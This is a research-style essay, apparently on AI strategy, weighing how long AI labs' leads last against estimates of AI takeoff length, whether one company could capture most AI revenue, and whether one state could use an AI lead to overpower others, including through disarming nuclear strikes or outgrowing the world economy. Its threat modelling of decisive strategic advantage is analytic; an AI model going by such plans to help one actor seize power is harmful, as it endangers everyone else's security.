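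Theft could remove most of a lead at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The AI Futures Project's August update judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, though they might be protecting their weights better than their other secrets. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and continue the research. The update's low-confidence guess is that China has about 12 percent of the relevant computing power.

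Hoarding knowledge, by contrast, helps a company keep its lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had the right to redact the findings, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

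Chips also protect a lead, and American export controls are meant to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The controls may hinder a follower's own research more than its use of stolen methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. A follower that knew the methods could therefore match those models with less computing power than people had assumed. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better methods takes many experiments.

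Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs may also pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. Developers of open models would find this hard to copy because many people run those models on their own machines and send no feedback.

The leader's own AI may matter more than any of this if it speeds up the leader's research more than rivals' AI speeds up theirs. METR's figures offer weak evidence of such an effect. Anthropic's models have recently been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, while the figure for all developers' models together is 1.4. If rivals were progressing at 1.4 times the old rate, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress at the old rate on them every year, which would take them about four months to make up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports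 that METR also considered two more mundane explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

### When does AI research speed itself up?

The feedback loop behind a takeoff is in software. AI helps researchers find a better algorithm, the algorithm produces a more capable model from the same chips, and that model does more and better research. In principle, this loop could continue without new data centres.

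The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over a company's coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", or judgement about what to investigate, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which has the taste of the best human and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, which the model defines as having a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over a typical professional.

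The loop may not accelerate, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and each improvement may require more work than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its capability doubles the amount of research it completes in a month. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes the same time. If it requires less than twice as much, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would take if the first took six months.

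| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 19 months |
| 1.6 times | 0.8 times | 27 months |
| 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 2.5 times | 1.25 times | 17 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Tom Davidson, who earlier forecast a takeoff of about three years, has since studied the question at Forethought, a research organisation. He and Tom Houlden looked mainly at how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. The AI Futures Project looks instead at how quickly research taste improves. In its model, the fastest takeoffs usually happen when better taste alone makes each doubling shorter than the last. In other runs, the feedback loop dies out and superintelligence arrives only once there are more chips.

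### Limits from chips and experiments

The main objection to a short takeoff is that research also needs experiments, which need chips. A company that added a million AIs to its research staff but no data centres would soon have far more ideas than it could test. In the table's terms, doubling capability might then multiply the research done each month by only 1.5. If each doubling still required 1.6 times as much research as the last, the doublings would get slightly longer instead of shorter, and ten of them would take almost seven years instead of 27 months.

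*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes a more general argument about bottlenecks, based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as ever, the job goes only ten times faster. *AI 2027* assumed that research would go 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times faster with a superintelligent one. For a 250-fold speed-up, no more than 0.4 percent of today's research process could continue at its present pace. The scenario's forecasters thought the last step to superintelligence would take 95 years at human speed, or about two and a half weeks to five months at their assumed speed-ups of 250 to 2,000 times.

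A better algorithm is of little use until a company has trained a new model with it, and training takes time. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its forecasting model until August 2026, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that the forecasting model was still missing similar delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he imposed a minimum of six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything.

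Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, argued against this objection in 2025, saying that companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Another answer is that AI could help design and manufacture chips, which would relieve the shortage if takeoff lasted long enough. For that reason Halstead capped many of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. Both answers give more reason to rule out a takeoff of several decades than to think it could be over in months.

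### How much AI research does AI already do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, which is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but a constant bias would not explain so steep a rise.

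AI systems also show early signs of progress in research taste, the skill on which the AI Futures Project's fastest takeoffs depend. The project's August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on research problems with checkable answers, though much real research has no such answers.

How much of the work AI does is a separate question from how much it speeds the work up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers do more than write code, but Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code's quality had not fallen, the increase would more than double a researcher's total output in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that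 AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR saw reasons to suspect that such answers are too high.

METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring what matters for takeoff, which is how fast the models themselves improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated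 research in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since faster employees still share the same chips. The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 percent. If METR is right, the need to run experiments has not prevented a first acceleration. It could still slow progress later, when AI has taken over most of the human work and chips are the main constraint.

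### Forecasts of takeoff length

Forecasters now agree more about when takeoff might start than about how long it would last. After reading METR's study, Lifland and colleagues all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which would leave at most a year between the two milestones.

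Estimates of the whole takeoff vary more:

| Forecast | Start and end points | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | 9 months between the median dates |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Fully automated coding to superintelligence | 30% chance of under a year, 60% of under three years |
| Davidson's toy model, as used in November 2026 | Present AI to superintelligence | About a year, if software alone can sustain the acceleration |

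The nine-month estimate in the first row has a very long tail. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gave April 2028 as its median date for superintelligence, but its range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Lifland likewise gives a 40 percent chance that takeoff lasts longer than three years. His model alone produced a 43 percent chance of takeoff finishing within three years, and he raised it to 60 percent mainly to allow for automated chip production. Davidson's estimate applies only if the software loop accelerates at all.

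In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. If three years of progress happened in one, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at recent rates. If ten years of progress did, the same lead would equal two and a half years.

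A simpler, deliberately conservative model gives later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, and projects that AI research will be almost completely automated in late 2032. The model does not rely on superhuman research taste, but in most of its simulations research output still rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. It dates from February 2026, so it does not account for the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic.

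The forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025, improvements to the AI Futures Model moved its authors' median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had partly reversed that change, moving Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts moved forward again in November. These revisions concern when takeoff starts, which can at least be estimated by extrapolating trends. Kokotajlo has said that he trusts the model even less on takeoff speeds.

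### Comparing leads with takeoffs

Takeoff lasts 18 months in Gan's scenario, so a three-month lead is a sixth of it. If takeoff lasted nine months, the same lead would be a third. The next table converts such fractions into the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. As in the earlier example of steady growth, the table assumes that takeoff multiplies capability by 1,000 and that the lead stays the same length throughout.

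| Lead | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 1,000 | 32 | 5.6 |

The three-month row applies if Kimi's lag is a fair measure of the leader's advantage. The nine-month row applies if the leader has also kept a much better model to itself for half a year, or if private benchmarks are more accurate. The two rows differ by a factor of 3 in the slowest takeoff and a factor of 100 in the fastest, so errors in measuring leads matter most when takeoff is short.

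However, leads are unlikely to stay the same length. As in Kokotajlo's corrected model, whether they shrink depends on how much of the leader's progress is private. Measurements of public models cannot show how much is private, because companies do not publish the relevant discoveries.

Estimates of the present lead range from about two to ten months, without accounting for unreleased models. Credible estimates of takeoff length range from under a year to more than a decade, and in some of the forecasters' simulations AI never reaches superintelligence without more chips. The length of takeoff therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty about how much of it today's leads would cover.

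## When could one company capture most of the commercial value?

A lead in capability earns money only if customers will pay extra for the better model, and they will not pay much extra when a rival's model does the job almost as well. The leader's profit therefore depends on how far behind the next supplier is and how hard it is for customers to switch. One company could capture most of the value if capability more than doubled over the length of its lead, or if its customers could not practically switch. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had equally capable public models and had traded places in sales within the year.

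### Forces toward a single winner

AI models are expensive to create but cheap to run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. The company with the most customers can spread its training costs over the most sales, and it can sell the same model for writing code, planning holidays and giving health advice.

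If the cost of staying at the frontier rises faster than sales, the market can support fewer companies. Suppose the industry earns $60 billion a year after running costs, and each company needs $20 billion a year to keep up, so three companies can survive. If that cost triples every year while the industry's earnings only double, the industry can support two companies after one year and only one after two years.

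So far, sales have kept pace with spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and had grown another 3.5-fold by August 2026.

Customers' prompts and corrections also help a company improve its model, which attracts more customers. Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters, but they do not consider user data the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging company can benefit more from extra data than the leader if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. Unlike members of a social network, ChatGPT users also don't gain much when others join.

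Customers may find it harder to leave a provider once its AI is built into their work. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that an AI agent that has learned someone's habits and preferences is hard to replace. Businesses also build software around a particular model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that providers use different formats for connecting models to outside tools, so a customer who switches has to write adapters. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, removes only part of that work. The survey predicts that profits will move from the models' output to these connections and to customers' stored data, so leaving a provider could become harder even as prices fall.

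During a takeoff, the strongest force favoring one company would probably be its use of its own best model for research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could keep widening the leader's lead as long as further progress does not become too difficult. Unlike the loop from user data, it needs no customers. Korinek and Vipra reason that if the loop led to AI that could do any work a person can, the market for AI models would be the entire economy.

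### Forces against

Korinek and Vipra's own paper shows how fast a lead can disappear. Its first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as far ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. Price competition was close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of interchangeable products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. AI companies selling at that price can't recover the cost of training their models.

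Many people already use several suppliers. In a survey of 170 active users of AI assistants, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 percent used at least two and 53 percent used three or more. The sample is small, and individuals can switch more easily than companies that have built software on a model. But businesses are also looking at alternatives. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were just as good.

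Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for older capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company would struggle to keep an advantage unless it kept improving its models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers the threat smaller than it looks, because frontier companies' prices are also falling at every level of capability. These companies can match the price of an open model, but they still lose their margin when they do.

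### What a lead could earn: an illustration

Suppose that the value of AI to customers is proportional to its capability, that capability doubles every *d* months, and that the leader is *L* months ahead. Suppose also that competition removes all profit on AI that followers can match. Customers can then buy AI from followers at cost that is worth a fraction 2^(−*L*/*d*) as much as the leader's. The leader can profit only from the remaining 1 − 2^(−*L*/*d*) of its AI's value.

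| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 months | 21% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 month | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A company with a three-month lead can profit from about a sixth of the value when capability doubles every year, and from seven-eighths when it doubles every month. The leader captures more than half whenever its lead is longer than the doubling time.

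The same reasoning applies to costs. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which providers compete for each user's queries. Nearly all the queries go to the cheapest provider that is good enough, and that provider's average profit per query approaches the difference between its cost and the second-cheapest provider's. In both cases, a company earns only its advantage over the next-best supplier, however valuable the product is.

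The assumptions omit several things that affect how much the leader earns. Its share may be smaller than the table suggests, because someone whose old model already did the job will not pay twice as much for one that is twice as capable. Customers will also keep some of the gain, since they have no reason to switch if the extra price equals what the improvement is worth to them. Slow switching raises the leader's share by letting it earn money on capabilities that rivals have already matched. The leader must also pay for chips, staff and the next training run out of its revenue.

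The table also assumes the lead stays fixed as progress accelerates. If public research drives the acceleration, leads shrink along with doubling times, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model. A lead of 0.3 months with a doubling time of 1.2 months gives the same 16 percent as a lead of 3 months with a doubling time of 12. So one company's share rises sharply only if most of its progress stays private.

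Mozilla's estimates of a 4.4-month gap between closed and open models and a 5.5-month doubling time would give a share of 43 percent. But that share is for all the closed companies together, and competition among them would reduce it further.

The profit on a new capability can vanish quickly, as it did with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own for $0.55. Du infers that o1's price had reflected market power more than cost. But by the second quarter, reasoning models were again selling for 23 times as much as other models. A leader can apparently regain its premium, but only with a new model.

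### Sales and market shares in 2026

OpenAI had an early lead in sales. Korinek and Vipra cite figures in which OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, while Google took 7 percent. Du puts OpenAI's share at 65 percent in early 2023 and 34 percent three years later. Over the same period, the sum of the squared percentage shares, a standard index of concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is like going from slightly more than two equal companies to almost five. Du's market shares are less certain than Du's prices, because the listed data sources cover prices and models rather than sales.

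Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. The table shows annualised revenue, which is recent revenue converted to a yearly rate.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | $50–70 billion |

The first two rows use You and Bye's figures, with OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 calculated from the combined total. The November figure for Anthropic comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who thought OpenAI was heading for about $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported in September that OpenAI was near that level. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a much lower figure, unchanged for two months. The reports may count revenue differently, but Anthropic was ahead on either figure.

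Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue thus rose from 30 percent to about 62 percent in seven months. OpenAI's early lead had not locked in its customers. But when customers can switch this easily, a company with a clearly better model could quickly win most of the market, though it would also find that lead harder to keep.

The companies' present profits do not come from a large gap in capability. Parekh notes that their best public models were tied on Epoch AI's index in November and had the same top list price. In the illustration, neither would earn anything from being ahead. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent that quarter, before stock-based pay and charitable charges. Customers may prefer one model for particular tasks or find switching inconvenient.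 Scarce chips may also protect margins, because a company that cannot serve many more customers gains little from undercutting its rival.

Investors valued each company at about $1.2 trillion in November. They might expect the two to share the market, or they might expect one to take nearly all of it but have no idea which. We therefore can't tell from the valuations whether the race is winner-take-all.

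### Who gains when prices fall?

Users who need only a fixed level of capability gain most. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75 percent accuracy fell in under 18 months, from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down, which is the pattern the illustration assumes.

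People who always buy the newest model save much less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied the list prices of models across the market between January 2025 and July 2026. The price per token of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40 percent a year, because new models cost about as much as the ones they surpassed and could do more. Even the adjusted prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data were too thin to establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

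The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to get a fixed result, which may mean using a smaller model or fewer tokens. Zhu tracks list prices per token, which exclude discounts, across the whole range of models. Du finds a similar split between old and new capabilities. The price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear downward trend.

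Nils Lehr, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that AI companies have been able to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors to users.

The companies that supply chips and data centres gain while computing power is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent of its $17 billion in revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion went on short-term compute. Anthropic told investors that this compute cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals and was the main reason for its operating loss that quarter, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth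 by about $600 million, far less than it paid for short-term compute.

Suppliers' gains may not last. In early 2024, analysts estimated that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But alternatives are growing. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. More supply would lower the price of compute, and competition would probably push model makers to pass much of the saving on to users.

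Model makers gain only if usage grows faster than prices fall or if they keep releasing better models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. However, it had committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Williams (2026) estimated in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. If demand levels off, the company could attract more customers than its competitors and still struggle to pay its suppliers.

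Google is both one of those suppliers and a competitor, and its parent company has invested in Anthropic. If Anthropic's models beat Google's, Google would therefore recover part of its loss. These ties reduce the winner's advantage, *W*, for Google but not for a rival that sells only models.

### When being second pays

A company that releases a new kind of AI first may win customers before its rivals arrive, but it is also the first to risk releasing an unsafe product. Choi and colleagues model two companies that can each release a system immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it. The first to release keeps more than half the market if its system proves safe and its rival enters later. A company that releases an unsafe system withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

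In an illustrative example, a company with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one, and each system has a 20 percent risk of being unsafe. A company that releases alone without testing earns an average of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 in the first period. If both companies release, they split the market and the expected loss, so each loses an average of 0.05. In this example, testing would detect every unsafe system, there is a 72 percent chance that both systems are safe, and profits in the second period count as much as those in the first.

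| First company's later share of the market | Expected gain from not being second | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both wait, or both rush |
| 70% | 0.144 | Both rush |

At 70 percent, the gain exceeds the 0.1 cost of going first alone, so each company rushes regardless of what the other does. Each then earns 0.39 over the two periods, less than the 0.44 it would have earned if both had tested. At 60 percent, neither would go first alone, but each would rush if it expected its rival to, because joining costs only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. In the second period, *W* is 0.57 if the first company's share is 70 percent and 0.18 if it is 55 percent.

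A company earns more by waiting when its rival's experience is more informative than its own tests. Suppose the two systems have the same flaws, each company's tests catch only half of unsafe systems, and the first company to release keeps 55 percent of the market. The first company earns 0.34 on average, while the second, which releases only after seeing that the first system is safe, earns 0.36. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which neither company releases early because each hopes to learn from the other, even though both would earn more by releasing early together.

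Similarity between systems makes a rival's release more informative, which gives a company a reason to wait. But it also makes it more likely that both systems are safe, and being first matters most when they are. Choi and colleagues find that rushing becomes more likely overall as systems become more alike and as the advantage of being first grows.

The reward for waiting also depends on how quickly problems appear and whether companies can undo them. In the model, the danger becomes clear within one period, and withdrawing the system stops the harm. If takeoff lasted nine months and a serious flaw took six to appear, a company that waited for the evidence would miss most of the takeoff. If the flaw caused a shared catastrophe, the waiting company would suffer too and would have no second period in which to use what it had learned.

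## When could one state overpower the rest, and what would the others keep?

States that fall behind in AI still have other protections, including armies, nuclear weapons, factories and allies. The leader would have to overcome these before it had a decisive strategic advantage. A company's customers are protected differently, because they can limit how much it takes from them by going elsewhere if they dislike its prices.

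*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as thinking that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved fast enough, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. But a lead of months in software does not give a state the same lead in everything else. Some steps from better AI to dominance need only computers, while others need shipyards, robots or the obedience of millions of people.

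### From better AI to better weapons

Cyberattacks would probably come first, because they need no new factories. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great advantage in conventional war if it could disable an enemy's military networks and keep its own secure. But the victim could repair its systems or switch to backups, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force while the networks were down. If each side had penetrated the other's systems, neither could be sure its own operations would work, and Fearon thinks this might make both more reluctant to attack.

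New weapons take longer, because even if an AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people or robots still have to build the factories, make the drones and train with them. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that state may not have the best model. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity supports this view.

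Better conventional weapons may be enough to defeat a state without nuclear arms. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for example, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon expects a state with such weapons to take territory from a nuclear power only where the defender does not consider that territory vital. He also worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

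### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear deterrence works because a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can win such a crisis if it cares more than its opponent about what is at stake.

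To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a rival kept 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all only 13 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, at least one would survive 18 percent of the time.

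The rival can also make the attacker's task harder by deploying decoys, keeping bombers in the air and disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon allows one exception, an AI capable of reliable mind control, but he thinks a state facing that would have worse problems than the loss of its deterrent.

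*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is less reassuring. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The state leading in AI could then build enough of it to make a disarming strike realistic, while states with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time.

Defenders are slow at present. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020, is due to be finished in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. An 18-month takeoff would be over long before a follower could replace its submarines.

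But the leader also starts with its existing shipyards and factories, so for a while it might know how to disarm its rivals without having the equipment. A follower can set up decoys and disconnect its networks faster than the leader can build a new fleet, so the follower's deterrent would probably survive the takeoff itself. The greater danger comes afterwards, if AI lets the leader build sensors, interceptors and missiles in huge numbers before anyone else can. Fearon's argument is convincing if the leader has roughly today's industry, but weaker if its industry has grown ten or a hundred times larger.

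### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had the kind of lead that other states now worry about. It tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Americans seriously discussed using those years to build up their arsenal and then threaten a nuclear attack, which could have made the United States a world government. Instead, the government proposed international oversight of atomic energy, which had little chance amid Cold War tensions, and kept expanding its stockpile. The monopoly gave the United States great influence but did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

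The United States had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint. Its early bombs were few, and each was far weaker than the thermonuclear weapons that followed. It could destroy cities with them, but it could not use them to occupy a continent or inspect every laboratory there. The United States also misjudged how much time it had. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that an American intelligence report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested a bomb only months after the report.

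A leader in AI might make a similar mistake, or fail to notice how far ahead it was. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that people will take some time to agree that superintelligence has arrived, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. Most leads of the length measured today would be gone after six months of debate.

The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly is weaker in other respects. Unlike the bomb, AI could help design better versions of itself, so a lead could grow more valuable every month during a takeoff. AI could also run factories, read intercepted messages and police an occupied country. On the other hand, no state could answer an American nuclear attack in kind before 1949, while several of the states that might lose an AI race could do so today. The monopoly shows that a state with a large lead may choose not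 to dominate, or may find domination too difficult, but it is only one case, and a different government might have chosen differently.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a state might overpower the others without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, so a country that starts out larger grows faster, and its share of world output keeps rising.

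Even growth at a steady rate would change the balance quickly if other countries did not share in it. Suppose a country has a quarter of world output and the others grow by 3 percent a year. To reach 90 percent, its output must rise from a third of the others' combined output to nine times as much as theirs, a 27-fold increase in the ratio. The last column of the table shows what happens if the others copy its technology after a year and grow just as fast from then on.

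| Leader's annual growth | Time to half of world output | Time to 90% | Leader's share if others catch up in growth after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 50 years | 26% |
| 30% | 4.7 years | 14 years | 30% |
| 100% | 1.7 years | 5 years | 39% |
| 300% | 10 months | 2.4 years | 56% |

Half of world output is an important threshold because the other countries can trade with each other. Countries that trade freely grow as if they were one economy, so three-quarters of the world could outgrow a country with the remaining quarter. A country or bloc with more than half could stop trading with the rest and still pull ahead. In Davidson's growth equation, a side that starts with 60 percent of world output has 86 percent by the time its economy has grown tenfold, even if both sides have the same technology.

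The United States has about 25 percent of world output, and it and its allies together have more than half. Davidson thinks an AI lead could give the United States more than half without its allies. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden break temporarily cuts every country's output by two-thirds. He thinks a government might accept this if its economy were about to start doubling every year or faster. But it might not need to cut off trade, because if everyone knew it could win without trade, it could demand terms that kept it ahead.

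Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while the others can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Their AI might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made both its companies and its citizens richer. Davidson thinks a single country would probably need exceptional internal coordination to do that. He considers a bloc of the United States and its allies more likely to try, by extending current chip export controls to shut out authoritarian states.

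A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that spies would learn much less once AI had replaced human researchers. The commenter thought that even a small country could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, unless others attacked it or cut off nearly all its trade. This addresses the worry about spies better than the worry about exports, because a country that sells robots abroad gives buyers a chance to study them.

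A short takeoff in software does not by itself produce the growth rates in the table. Davidson originally estimated that factories, machines and other physical capital would double about once a year just after AI reached human level, which is the 100 percent row. On that estimate, a leader would have to keep its technology to itself for five years to reach 90 percent. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI research had already advanced rapidly. The leader therefore has to keep its advantage in AI through the industrial build-up as well as the takeoff.

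Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest of the solar system while it was ahead would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of space, since the others would anticipate the attempt and try to stop it.

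### Can rivals block the leader?

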